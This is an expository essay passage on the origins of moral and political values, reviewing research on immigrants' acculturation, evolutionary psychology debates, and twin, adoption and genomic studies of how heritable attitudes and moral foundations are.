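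Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain (2016), in *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?*, studied whom people learn from. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They tested 286 residents of East London: 108 immigrants who had grown up in Bangladesh, 79 people raised in the UK by Bangladeshi-raised parents, and 99 people whose parents were born and raised in the UK. Individualism appeared to come mainly from peers and the mass media, with little or no influence from parents. Collectivism, a stronger concern for one's group, appeared to come partly from the family. This difference could explain why individualism has risen in several countries without much fall in collectivism, and why the children of immigrants adopt only some of the majority's outlook.

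How fast migrants' attitudes change seems to depend on the subject. Röder, in *Immigrants' attitudes towards homosexuality*, found that the country of origin affected these attitudes long after migration, but that they shifted both within the first generation and between parents and children. Religious differences, especially those involving Muslim immigrants, persisted across generations. According to Gonnot and lo Polito (2023), in *Cultural Transmission and Political Attitudes*, immigrants in Western Europe adopt natives' views on immigration policy and political trust, but not on redistribution, which the two groups support equally on average. This is compatible with Luttmer and Singhal's result, because an average over all immigrants hides differences between countries of origin.

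More recent studies also find a good deal of convergence. Ladini (2025) reports in *Losing empathy with assimilation* that immigrants' attitudes toward other immigrants tend to become more like those of natives, with some exceptions among Muslims. Gülzau, Helbling and Morgenstern (2025) used surveys that included more than 2,000 first-generation migrants in 30 countries for *Liberal democratic values among immigrants in Europe*. According to the University of Mannheim's summary, *Immigrants share the fundamental values of democracy*, support for democracy was high, and a mid-single-digit percentage of immigrants rejected it, almost the same as among other people. But people who choose to move to a democracy may have liked democracy before they arrived.

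### A change within one generation

Historical change can help rule out genetic explanations if it is fast enough. In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, the philosopher David Buller describes an experiment in which biologists moved guppies to waters with fewer predators. Within 18 generations, which would take humans about 450 years, the fish had evolved to mature later and have fewer but larger offspring. Genetic change could therefore have contributed to differences that developed over a thousand years, such as those in the study of the Church, though nobody has shown that it did.

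American attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster. Gallup found that 27% of US adults thought such marriages should be legally valid in 1996, and 70% in 2021. People who became adults between the two polls made up roughly 40% of the adult population in 2021. If all of them had been in favor, and support among older people had stayed at 27%, overall support would have been about 56%. Many older people must therefore have changed their minds, which no genetic change can explain.

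It is less clear that they changed their values. Someone who always cared about fairness and stable families may have started to support same-sex marriage after a friend came out as gay, or after learning more about same-sex couples. The polls show that a moral attitude can change within 25 years, but not how much of that change came from a change in values.

### What people learn easily and what they resist

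Learning depends on evolved mechanisms. Suppose a girl learns how women behave by watching her parents. Tooby and Cosmides ask why she copies her mother more than her father. She must already have some way of deciding whom to copy. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, they accept that culture now changes much faster than genes can, but argue that culture is still a product of the minds that create and learn it.

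Experiments on animals show that such mechanisms make some things easier to learn than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a laboratory-raised monkey that learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey's fear, but didn't learn to fear flowers in the same way. Rats learn to avoid a food that has made them sick, but don't learn to connect sickness with a sound or a light.

Something similar may be true of human norms. In parts of Taiwan, until the early twentieth century, many families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she was meant to marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied the records of thousands of these marriages and found that the couples divorced more often and had fewer children than couples who met when they were older, particularly if the girl had arrived before about age three. Wolf concluded that people who grow up together seldom feel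 attracted to each other, presumably because growing up together was a reliable sign of being brother and sister. The custom still lasted for generations, so the aversion made the norm hard to live with but didn't prevent it.

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective communities, had a similar experience. In many of them, children slept in communal houses, away from their parents. Members had chosen this way of life and many believed in it, but nearly all kibbutzim had given up the practice by the end of the 1990s, partly because mothers wanted their children at home. Income sharing lasted longer in some kibbutzim. Luttmer and Singhal mention research showing that kibbutzim with ties to socialist parties can sustain more redistribution. Ideology seems to have influenced what members did with their money more than where they wanted their children to sleep.

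Some mechanisms of learning may come from culture. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people largely learn how to learn from others, and *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* cites growing evidence for her view. Consistent with her view, *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that cultures differ in how much people rely on information from others. But a child can't learn everything about learning from other people, because she already needs some ability to learn from them.

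### Buller's criticism of evolutionary psychology

Buller accepts that evolution shaped the mind but doubts that it produced the hundreds or thousands of specialized mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides propose. He rejects their argument from sexual recombination and suggests that the main human adaptation is plasticity itself. The developing brain produces a large excess of connections, then loses many of them as cells compete. The winners are mostly the cells that receive the strongest signals, largely from the senses. Buller says genes guide the growth but not the pruning, so the specialized parts of adult brains come mainly from experience. He compares this to the immune system, where natural selection produced the process that makes antibodies but not each particular antibody.

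In this account, a child starts with a few learning biases. Babies like to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and don't prefer real faces to blobs. Their skill at recognizing faces develops gradually from this bias. Buller also thinks that one general mechanism can solve very different problems. Tooby and Cosmides joked that a woman who chose a mate with the same taste mechanism she used for food would choose a strange mate. Buller replies that a girl who copies her elders will learn to choose both juicy peaches and a husband by watching how they choose each.

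If Buller is right, plasticity could lead two adults with no relevant genetic differences to develop minds that differ in design, as well as in the settings of shared mechanisms. Reading may be an example, since people who learn to read develop a brain area that specializes in written words, and people who never learn do not. Whether any moral concern develops in this way is an open question.

The philosopher Stephen Downes, in *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, called Buller's criticisms "devastating", while Edouard Machery and Clark Barrett argued in *Debunking Adapting Minds* (2006) that they fail. Barrett's later book, *The Shape of Thought*, gives the most relevant reply on plasticity. According to the summary in Cognition and Culture's *'The Shape of Thought' Book Club*, a mechanism can be both specialized and flexible, and learning depends partly on pre-existing mechanisms.

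The dispute over cheating matters for values because an evolved ability to spot cheats would give every society a common starting point for norms of fairness. The evidence comes from a test in which people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a rule. In one version, the rule is that a card with an R on one side must have a 2 on the other, and the cards show R, J, 2 and 8. Buller cites research in which only 4% of people correctly chose R and 8. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and 73% correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

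Cosmides attributes the difference to a mechanism for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Buller attributes it to logic, since the second rule imposes a duty, which draws attention to anyone who might be breaking it. In *Detecting cheaters*, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues (2005) replied that people do badly on many rules that impose duties. Even with the same rule, people do well when someone may have broken it deliberately and badly when any violation would be an innocent mistake. Brain damage can also impair reasoning about exchanges while leaving reasoning about safety precautions intact.

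This evidence seriously weakens Buller's explanation of the test, but it does not show how the ability develops. Buller accepts that adults have specialized brain structures, and an ability built by experience could respond to deliberate cheating, or fail after brain damage, just as an inborn one could.

On either view, people with the same inborn mechanisms can develop different values. If identical twins were separated at birth, one raised in Lamalera and the other among the Machiguenga, the first might grow up to be ashamed of offering a stranger less than half of a sum of money, while the second might see nothing wrong with keeping most of it. Both would be sincere, and they could disagree without either being wrong about the facts. If the second twin moved to Lamalera at 40, he might soon learn what people there expected and still not feel that he owed a stranger half.

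## The case for heritable differences in moral and political values

People also disagree with neighbors, brothers and sisters who grew up in much the same surroundings. Some researchers argue that genetic differences help explain why. Their main evidence comes from twin studies, and they have far more of it for political attitudes than for moral values.

### How a twin study works

Children tend to share their parents' politics, but they get both their genes and their home from the same two people, so the resemblance doesn't show which matters. Comparing identical and fraternal twins helps separate the two influences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variation between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If genetic differences had nothing to do with an attitude, identical twins should be no more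 alike in it than fraternal twins.

The usual measure of likeness is the correlation, which is 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always match. The simplest twin model divides the variance in a trait into three shares. A is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the heritability. C is the shared environment, meaning influences that make people raised in the same family alike. E is the non-shared environment, meaning influences that make them differ, together with measurement error. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so

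identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = ½A + C

The difference between the correlations is half of A, and doubling it gives the heritability. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that scores on a scale of severity toward criminals correlate at 0.64 in identical twins and 0.44 in fraternal twins. Then

A = 2 × (0.64 − 0.44) = 0.40

C = 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24

E = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

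Doubling the difference between the two correlations also doubles any error in it. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this alone adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the true heritability would be 0.30, not 0.40.

### Twins' political attitudes

Psychologists and geneticists were publishing twin studies of social attitudes by the 1980s, but few political scientists paid attention until Alford, Funk and Hibbing published *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* in 2005. They analyzed a survey of American twins, most of them from Virginia. The twins had responded to 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty" and "school prayer", with agree, disagree or uncertain. For most items, the researchers had answers from about 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 fraternal pairs. They excluded brother-sister pairs because identical twins are always the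 same sex.

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all 28 items. On the death penalty, the correlations were 0.56 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability estimate of 0.32. Some of the other estimates follow.

| Attitude | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Death penalty | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
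| Gay rights | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Abortion | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Average of the 28 items | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Conservatism index (all 28 items) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Party affiliation | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The index of conservatism, which adds up all the answers, was more heritable than any single item. Alford and colleagues explain that a person's answer to one question may depend on a chance experience or a misreading, and that these effects tend to cancel out across 28 questions.

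Party affiliation depended much more on family upbringing. The researchers had expected this because studies of religion had found that children mostly got their denomination from their parents, while how devout they were as adults was more heritable.

Even identical twins, with the same genes and the same parents, often disagreed about politics. Their scores on the index correlated at 0.65, so the typical difference between them was about 59% as large as between two strangers (the square root of 1 − 0.65). Measurement error explains some of that difference, but not all of it.

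Five years later, Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues returned to the same survey in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010), with a model that also included the twins' parents and other siblings. They used repeat answers from nearly 4,000 of the older twins, collected two years after the first survey, to separate measurement error from the non-shared environment. Most of the heritability estimates for single attitudes were between 0.3 and 0.7. For the death penalty, they were 0.38 among men and 0.47 among women. Direct teaching by parents seemed to explain little, except for party identification.

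For the overall index, the heritability was 0.58 among men and 0.34 among women. Measurement error accounted for another 38% of the variance among men and 34% among women. Without that error, genetic differences would account for about 93% of the variance among men but only 52% among women. There is no obvious reason why women's politics should depend so much less on their genes than men's, so the estimates are probably much too rough to justify two decimal places.

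The general finding holds across several surveys. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* (2014) pooled nine studies from five democracies, which questioned more than 12,000 pairs of twins over four decades. Genetic differences helped explain differences in ideology in every period and country, and on almost every measure. The one exception was a question that used the phrase "Left–Right", perhaps because many people aren't sure what it means.

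### Political knowledge and changes of mind

People can have strong concerns without knowing which party or policy reflects them. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (Kalmoe and Johnson, 2022) compared the heritability of conservatism among Minnesota twins with different levels of political knowledge. The study covered 577 people and measured knowledge with five questions, such as which branch of government interprets the constitution (Dolan, *New research indicates political knowledge facilitates the expression of innate ideological predispositions*, 2021). Heritability was 74% in the best-informed fifth, 57% in the whole sample and 29% in the less-informed half.

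Marginal Revolution's *How the heritability of politics works?* (2022) suggests that people may inherit values but need education to learn where those values put them on the political spectrum. If so, giving people more information could make their opinions more heritable, not more alike. Measurement error could also explain part of the gap. People who know little about politics answer less consistently, and twin studies count inconsistent answers as non-shared environment, which lowers the heritability estimate. The best-informed fifth also contained only about 115 people, so the figure of 74% is very uncertain.

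Twin studies that question the same people repeatedly can show whether genes also influence how attitudes change. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues followed 2,471 Danish twins for ten years. Dolan's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* (2024) reports that the participants were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered questions in 2009, 2012 and 2019. The questions covered social issues such as crime, homosexuality and national customs, and the economic issues of taxes and inequality.

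Rasmussen and colleagues found that genes and environment both helped keep attitudes stable in their sample, but only the environment explained changes. On social questions, the changes came from the shared environment, so twins moved in the same direction whether or not they were identical. On economic questions, experiences that only one twin had also contributed.

In an earlier study, *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues followed one group of Danish twins and one of American twins for three to four years. Genes contributed to the stability of social attitudes in both countries, but to the stability of economic attitudes only in the United States. A longer follow-up may have detected a genetic influence in Denmark that this shorter one missed, or genes may matter more for some attitudes in some places.

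### The dispute over moral foundations

The evidence on morality is thinner, and researchers disagree about it more. Much of the argument concerns moral foundations theory, which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues. According to the theory, moral judgments come from at least five intuitive concerns, called moral foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, or the avoidance of what is degrading or impure. A questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each one. Haidt's group expected the scores to be partly heritable, like most other psychological traits.

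In 2016 the political scientist Kevin Smith and four colleagues, including Alford, Hibbing and Hatemi, tested this on Australian twins and found little evidence that the foundations were heritable. People's answers also changed a good deal between the first survey, around 2008, and the second, about two years later.

Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), blamed the questionnaire. The first survey used only two questions for each foundation, and Haidt's group had already tried and discarded three of the ten. He compared the reliability of longer and shorter versions, meaning how well the answers to questions about the same foundation agree with each other. In answers from 28,596 people, average reliability was 0.74 with six questions per foundation and 0.53 with the two that Smith's team had used. He argued that the study's measurements were too crude to show whether people's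 moral foundations had changed.

The team had defended the two-question scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 or more with longer scales, but the longer scales included the same two questions. Haidt repeated the comparison with random numbers and got a correlation of 0.74.

An unreliable measure lowers the estimate of heritability. The expected estimate is roughly the true heritability multiplied by the measure's reliability. If a moral foundation had a true heritability of 0.40, a scale with a reliability of 0.53 would give an estimate of about 0.21, and one with a reliability of 0.74 would give about 0.30. A heritability of 0.21 is easy to miss in a sample of ordinary size.

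Smith and Hatemi (2020) later reanalyzed the data in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, using a method meant to favor Haidt. Among other things, they dropped every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. They estimated heritability at 0.12 to 0.14 with ten questions and 0.23 to 0.24 with twenty. The increase is what we would expect if Haidt was right about the short scales. Even so, the estimates remained low, and a model with no genetic influence fitted the answers just as well.

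Zakharin and Bates (2022) then reported much higher figures from two twin studies with a total of 2,020 participants. They estimated heritability at 49% for a broad concern with individuals, which lies behind the care and fairness foundations, and 66% for a broad concern with the group, which lies behind loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their estimate for a general tendency to find things morally important was 40%.

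The conflict between these results and those of Smith's team is smaller than it looks. Zakharin and Bates used a model that estimates the traits behind people's answers and leaves out much of the error in any one question, so their percentages should be higher than those for raw scores. Their evidence was also weaker for the separate foundations, since three of the five genetic influences specific to one foundation were not statistically significant. Zakharin and Bates suggest that people may learn some distinctions, such as that between loyalty and authority, but also that their short questionnaires may have missed a real effect. The results make it fairly likely that broad moral concerns are heritable, but not that each foundation has its own genetic basis.

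Researchers who divide morality differently get different results. A preprint summarized in Health & Medicine Week (2024) tested a theory of seven moral concerns (family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights), each of which helps people solve a problem of cooperation. In a large sample of twins, models with fewer than seven factors fitted the answers poorly, and several heritable influences seemed to affect those answers. Zakharin and Bates had found the general factor to be substantially heritable, but in this study it was not significantly heritable and may only have reflected a habit of giving high ratings.

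### Dilemmas, utilitarian beliefs and basic values

Smith and Hatemi, who had doubted that the moral foundations are heritable, did find heritability when they changed the method. They gave twins moral dilemmas in which a person must decide whether to harm someone to save others, and genetic differences had a consistent and significant influence on the answers. They concluded that at least one kind of moral judgment is heritable. It isn't obvious what such dilemmas measure, however. Smith and Hatemi mention research in which people's answers had little to do with whether they otherwise cared about the greater good.

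A newer study by Timothy Bates separates two beliefs that such dilemmas mix up. Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. This involves both caring equally about everyone, including strangers, and being willing to harm some people to help a greater number. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* gives heritabilities of 58% for impartial concern and 42% for willingness to harm, based on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from Australia. With a sample of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

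Most of these studies measure attitudes and judgments about particular cases. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of values themselves. They sorted the results using Schwartz's scheme, in which concern for others is opposed to concern for one's own success, and openness to change is opposed to tradition and security. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect.

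The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range probably overstates how heritable values are, because small samples produce significant results only when the estimate happens to be high. It is also too wide to support a single figure for the heritability of values. But it does show that heritability extends beyond political attitudes to other values.

*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites twin studies in which altruism and trust, two traits close to values, were substantially heritable. The heritability of altruism tended to rise with age. Hatemi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in political attitudes. In earlier research on American twins aged 8 to 18, identical and fraternal twins were equally alike in their politics. Identical twins became more alike than fraternal twins only after they had left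 home. Parents may keep children's opinions close to their own for a while, and genetic differences may show once young people choose their own friends, jobs and news.

### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

Twin studies assume that, in the ways that affect a trait, identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments. Critics have attacked this assumption more than any other. Identical twins more often share a bedroom and friends, and people mistake them for each other. If this makes their politics more alike, twin studies wrongly count the effect as genetic.

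Defenders of the method point out that many parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have, yet identical twins whose parents believe they are fraternal still resemble each other as much as other identical twins do. Alford and colleagues also cite research in which twins who saw each other more often were not more alike in their attitudes. Identical twins raised apart also resemble each other more than fraternal twins raised apart, but such pairs are rare, and many had some contact or grew up in similar homes.

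Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used new data to test several purely environmental explanations of twins' political similarity, and found little support for them.

Hatemi and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing fraternal twins with ordinary siblings, who are just as closely related genetically. If being twins makes people's opinions more alike, fraternal twins should agree more than other siblings do. On the death penalty, the correlation was 0.41 for male fraternal twins and 0.28 for other brothers. For female fraternal twins it was 0.37, and for other sisters 0.31. But these differences were not statistically significant in the model that included all the relatives. Across all the attitudes, being twins had a significant effect in only six of 56 tests, when chance alone would produce about three.

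The comparison can detect an influence that affects both kinds of twins, but not one that affects only identical twins, such as the experience of having a double. Hatemi and colleagues consider such an influence unlikely, partly because it would need to have no effect during adolescence and then make identical twins' politics more alike after they left home.

Newer research makes a late influence of this kind a little easier to believe. Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell studied 1,440 German families with twins in three age groups, from adolescence to adulthood. They measured right-wing authoritarianism, which combines respect for authority and tradition with a wish to punish people who break the rules. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* reports that the environment shared only by twins had hardly any effect on adolescents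 but a larger one on the older groups. Twins do seem to keep influencing each other as adults, but this would inflate estimates of heritability only if the effect were stronger between identical twins than between fraternal twins.

A large study of twins throughout the United States, *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026), shows how much such influence can matter for earnings. Part of what people earn depends on which firm employs them, and this part looked heritable by the standard method. Its estimated heritability fell substantially when the researchers left out twins who worked at the same firm. Identical twins may have helped each other get jobs more often than fraternal twins did. One twin could bring the other into a church or a political party in the same way.

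In 2013 the political scientist Doron Shultziner raised a different objection. He accepted that identical twins have more similar politics than fraternal twins, but argued that this is because they react more similarly to the same conditions, and that those conditions determine which politics they adopt. Two rebellious identical twins might both become socialists if they grew up in a conservative town, but both oppose socialism if they grew up in a communist state. He concluded that twin studies can't show that political traits have a genetic basis.

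This is a good argument against genes for conservatism, but a weaker one against the heritability figures. Heritability includes indirect links, as in Block's earrings example. If rebellious people in a conservative town tend to become socialists, whether or not they are twins, then socialism is heritable in that town. The figure is wrong only if the similarity comes from being a twin, for example because teachers can't tell two brothers apart and treat them as one person. However, Shultziner's twins would give us no reason to expect their politics to be the same everywhere.

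### Couples with similar politics and the choice of sample

The method also assumes that, for the trait in question, parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers. This is clearly false for politics. In the Virginia survey, husbands' and wives' scores on the conservatism index correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.23 for height and almost zero for extraversion. Couples seem to choose each other partly for their opinions. In *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, partners were similar from the start of the relationship and did not become more so.

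This mistake makes heritability look too low. If both parents carry similar gene variants, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. If they shared 60% in the invented example, the difference of 0.20 between the two correlations would be 40% of A instead of half of it, so A would be 0.50 and the shared environment would fall from 0.24 to 0.14. Hatemi and colleagues included the parents mainly for this reason. Similar treatment would make heritability look too high, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows how closely.

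Twins may also differ from other people. The Virginia survey relied partly on volunteers and included more than twice as many pairs of identical sisters as identical brothers. Adding the twins' parents and non-twin siblings partly addresses this concern, because the estimates for most attitudes did not fall. The wider problem is that nearly all the samples come from the United States, Australia and northern Europe, and we can't assume that an estimate from Virginia in 1986 holds in Nigeria.

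### Adopted children

Parents usually give their children both genes and an upbringing, but adoption separates the two. Most adopted children are no more genetically similar to their adoptive parents than strangers are. If they still resemble those parents as adults, the likely reason is upbringing.

In a 2021 study of this kind, Emily Willoughby and colleagues compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose grown children were over 30 on average. The children's age matters because earlier studies had often questioned children who still lived at home. They found evidence of both genetic and environmental influence from parents on most of the seven political attitudes they measured. Genetic influence was greatest for religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing had the most effect on egalitarianism and on where people placed themselves politically.

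The study supports the twin research by finding a genetic influence without relying on any assumption about twins. But it also corrects that research, because it found that parents' effect on their children's politics can last into the children's thirties, while Hatemi and colleagues had found hardly any such effect. Upbringing may also help explain why the opinions of immigrants' children about redistribution partly follow those of their parents' country of birth, since adoptive families show that it can pass on such opinions without help from genes.

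Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies choose adoptive parents carefully, so adoptive homes vary less than other homes do, which can make upbringing look less important than it is. A sample of 394 families is also small for separating the causes of seven attitudes.

### Evidence from DNA

Researchers can also estimate heritability from the DNA of unrelated people. Some pairs of strangers are slightly more alike genetically than others. If the more genetically similar pairs also tend to have more similar attitudes, genetic differences probably contribute to differences in attitudes. This method doesn't compare twins, so the special treatment twins receive doesn't affect it.

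In 2012, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues used this method to study economic and political preferences in a Swedish sample. Common gene variants accounted for about half as much of the variation as twin and family studies had attributed to genes, though the estimates for individual preferences had wide margins of error. The method overlooks rare variants, so it should give a lower figure even if the twin studies are right, but twin studies may also overestimate heritability. The method's estimates can also be too high, because people with similar ancestry often live in the same region and share its politics.

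Comparisons within families avoid this last problem. Chance largely determines which half of each parent's genes a child receives, so genetic differences between siblings are close to a natural experiment. In 2018 Alexander Young and colleagues used this randomness to estimate heritability among about 55,000 people in Iceland. Their estimates were 55% for height and 17% for years of education, compared with 40% for education among the Virginia twins. The two populations differ, and the margin of error around the 17% was large, but the comparison suggests that twin studies may considerably exaggerate the heritability of traits that depend on society, such as political attitudes.

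Identifying the genes involved has proved much harder. Early reports that one or two genes affected voting or made people more sensitive to stress came from small samples. In 2005 Alford and colleagues used one of these reports, about a gene that affects the brain chemical serotonin, to show how genes and experience might interact. A 2019 study of several hundred thousand people found no support for that report. *Genetic influences on political ideologies* searched the whole genomes of thousands of Australians and Swedes and found no single variant that passed the usual test of significance. It concludes that the genetic influence probably comes from thousands of variants, each with a very small effect.

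Researchers can add up such small effects in a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many variants. In 2024 Tobias Edwards, Willoughby and two colleagues applied scores for education and for performance on cognitive tests to more than 300 adoptive and biological families. Within families, the sibling with the higher score tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Family background can't explain this difference, because siblings share it.

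The result is good evidence that some genetic differences affect political attitudes, but the sample was small, and the scores were made to predict how far people go in school and how well they do on tests, not their values. A sister with a higher score may have become more liberal because she was more likely to go to college and meet liberal people there. In a country where universities taught obedience to the state, the same genes might have made her more authoritarian.

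### How an opinion can be heritable

Opinions on property taxes were among the most heritable items in the 2005 analysis, at 0.41, and the twins' views on busing children to school to achieve racial integration were heritable too. Hatemi and colleagues point out that such issues are only a generation or two old, far too new for anyone to have evolved genes for them. They suggest that genes affect more general responses, such as how strongly a person reacts to threats or to outsiders, and that these responses then influence opinions on the issues of the day.

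Research on Norwegian twins has found that the genetic influences on political attitudes mostly do not overlap with those on the main personality traits, although Alford and colleagues had expected personality to explain much of the heritability of attitudes. Other routes from genes to attitudes may matter more, including people's own interests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* describes a twin study in which largely the same genetic influences affected how open people were to casual sex and whether they condemned recreational drugs. Someone who wants a committed partner and fears that drugs encourage promiscuity may come to see drug use as wrong.

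People also choose surroundings that suit them. Hatemi and colleagues imagine a girl with liberal leanings who decides to study at Berkeley, where the other students make her even more liberal. A twin study would count much of that change as genetic, although it would not have happened without Berkeley.

Heritability therefore sets no limit on how much attitudes can change. Heritability estimates for the Virginia twins' views on gay rights in 1986 were 0.28 in the simple analysis and between 0.44 and 0.51 in the one that included other relatives. Yet Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose rapidly between 1996 and 2021. Genetic differences may have helped determine who was more accepting than average at each point, even as the average rose.

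People would still disagree if they all had the same upbringing. Suppose the heritability of 0.43 for the conservatism index is correct, and all differences in environment vanished while genes kept the same effects. The variance in scores would fall by 57%, but the typical difference between two people would fall by only about a third, because it is proportional to the square root of the variance. If twin studies overestimate heritability and the true figure is 0.20, the typical difference would fall by a little more than half.

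## Whether genetic differences are of design or of degree

People can share a mental design and still differ genetically in how strongly each part of it responds, as when some people anger more easily than others. Attitudes such as support for the death penalty could then be heritable even though everyone has the same concerns.

Tooby and Cosmides compare genetic differences to what would happen if identical brains received 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places, plus a few larger ones. The microscopic injuries stand for the many gene variants that make a person slightly more anxious or slightly quicker to anger. The larger ones stand for mutations that stop part of the mind from working. In 1993, Han Brunner and colleagues described such a mutation in a Dutch family. It disabled the gene for an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and related brain chemicals, and the men who inherited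 it had mild intellectual disability and violent outbursts.

A mutation like this changes the design of a mind, but only by breaking something. It is harder to tell whether genes also give some people a different design that works. The reasons heritable differences persist offer some clues.

### Why heritable differences persist

If a gene variant leads people to have more surviving children, it should spread until everyone has it. Yet Arslan and Penke write in *Evolutionary genetics* that virtually every psychological difference between people shows some genetic influence. There are four main explanations for why this genetic variation persists.

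| Explanation | Why the variation persists | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by-product | The variants have too little effect on survival and reproduction for selection to remove them | No link between the trait and the number of children people have |
| Harmful mutations | New mutations appear as fast as selection removes old ones | Mostly rare variants, and worse outcomes when parents are related |
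| Balancing selection | Different levels of the trait do best in different conditions, or while they are rare | Common variants, and no level of the trait that is always best |
| Recent local adaptation | Selection is still changing the trait, or favors different levels in different places | Variants whose frequency has moved in one direction for thousands of years |

Tooby and Cosmides favor a version of the by-product explanation that involves disease. Parasites can go through almost a million generations during one human life, so they have time to adapt to the proteins in a particular person's body. A new mixture of proteins helps protect children from their parents' parasites, and rare proteins help protect people from everyone else's. Selection therefore keeps many protein variants in the population. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses that have the same layout but are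 built of wood, brick and stone, so termites in the wooden house can't spread to the others. Differences in temperament would be side effects of the differences in proteins.

This hypothesis may explain much of the variety in human immune genes, but it fits the data on the mind less well. It concerns differences in proteins, while about 90% of the variants that genome-wide studies have linked to traits and diseases lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. Variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, are mostly in or near genes that are active in the brain. Exceptions include C4, an immune gene that also affects the risk of schizophrenia.

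Even without parasites, a variant can be nearly neutral because its effect is small. Chance affects a variant's frequency more than selection does if the variant changes the number of children its carriers have by less than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the population. For much of human prehistory N was around 10,000, so the limit was about 0.005%. Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more outgoing than average have 5% more children. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) A variant that makes people 0.01 standard deviations more outgoing then gives them 0.05% more children, which is ten times the limit. A variant with an effect of 0.0005 standard deviations gives them 0.0025% more, which is half the limit. Selection can therefore act on a trait while many of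 the variants that influence it are almost neutral.

Harmful mutations are a plausible second source of variation. Suppose that one in 100,000 copies of a gene acquires a harmful mutation in each generation, and that each mutation reduces the carrier's number of children by 1%. Selection will remove mutations as fast as they appear once the share of damaged copies reaches

0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001

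or one in 1,000. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way, people will carry about ten such mutations on average, since everyone has two copies of nearly every gene. Some will carry five and others fifteen.

*Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* tested this explanation with DNA from more than 8,000 people. Common variants accounted for only 7.2% of the variation in personality on average, which suggested that rare variants or combinations of variants explained most of the heritability. People with more inbreeding in their ancestry also had less socially desirable levels of three of the four traits measured. Both results are consistent with harmful mutations, but the link with inbreeding could have another cause. People with less education tend to live closer to where they were born, so they are more likely to marry distant relatives, and their children may differ in personality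 for social reasons.

Later studies confirm that common variants explain little of the variation in personality. In a 2025 study of more than a million people, Ted Schwaba and colleagues estimated this share at about 5% to 9% for each of five main traits, or 11% to 16% after correcting for measurement error. Twin studies usually give a heritability of about 40%, and rare mutations may not fill the gap. When Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analyzed the complete genomes of almost 350,000 people in Britain, common variants accounted for about 68% of the heritability of 34 traits on average, and rare ones for about 20%. If personality is similar, part of the gap must come from combinations of genes or from overestimates in twin studies.

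### The case for balancing selection

In 2007, the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued that harmful mutations explain differences in intelligence, while balancing selection explains differences in personality. Intelligence is useful almost everywhere, but whether boldness helps depends on the situation. Daniel Nettle had made a similar argument the year before. He noted that outgoing people tend to have more sexual partners but also more accidents, and that anxious people suffer more stress but may notice dangers sooner.

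A trait can also be an advantage only while it is rare. In a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, pairs of animals compete for food worth V. "Hawks" fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs C, while "doves" retreat from hawks and share with each other. A hawk does well among doves and badly among hawks. If C is greater than V, both strategies do equally well when the share of hawks is

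V / C

so if the food is worth 2 and an injury costs 10, 20% of encounters will involve hawkish behavior from any given animal. This could mean that a fifth of the animals are always hawks, or that every animal acts like a hawk a fifth of the time. A stable mixture of behavior therefore doesn't require genetic differences.

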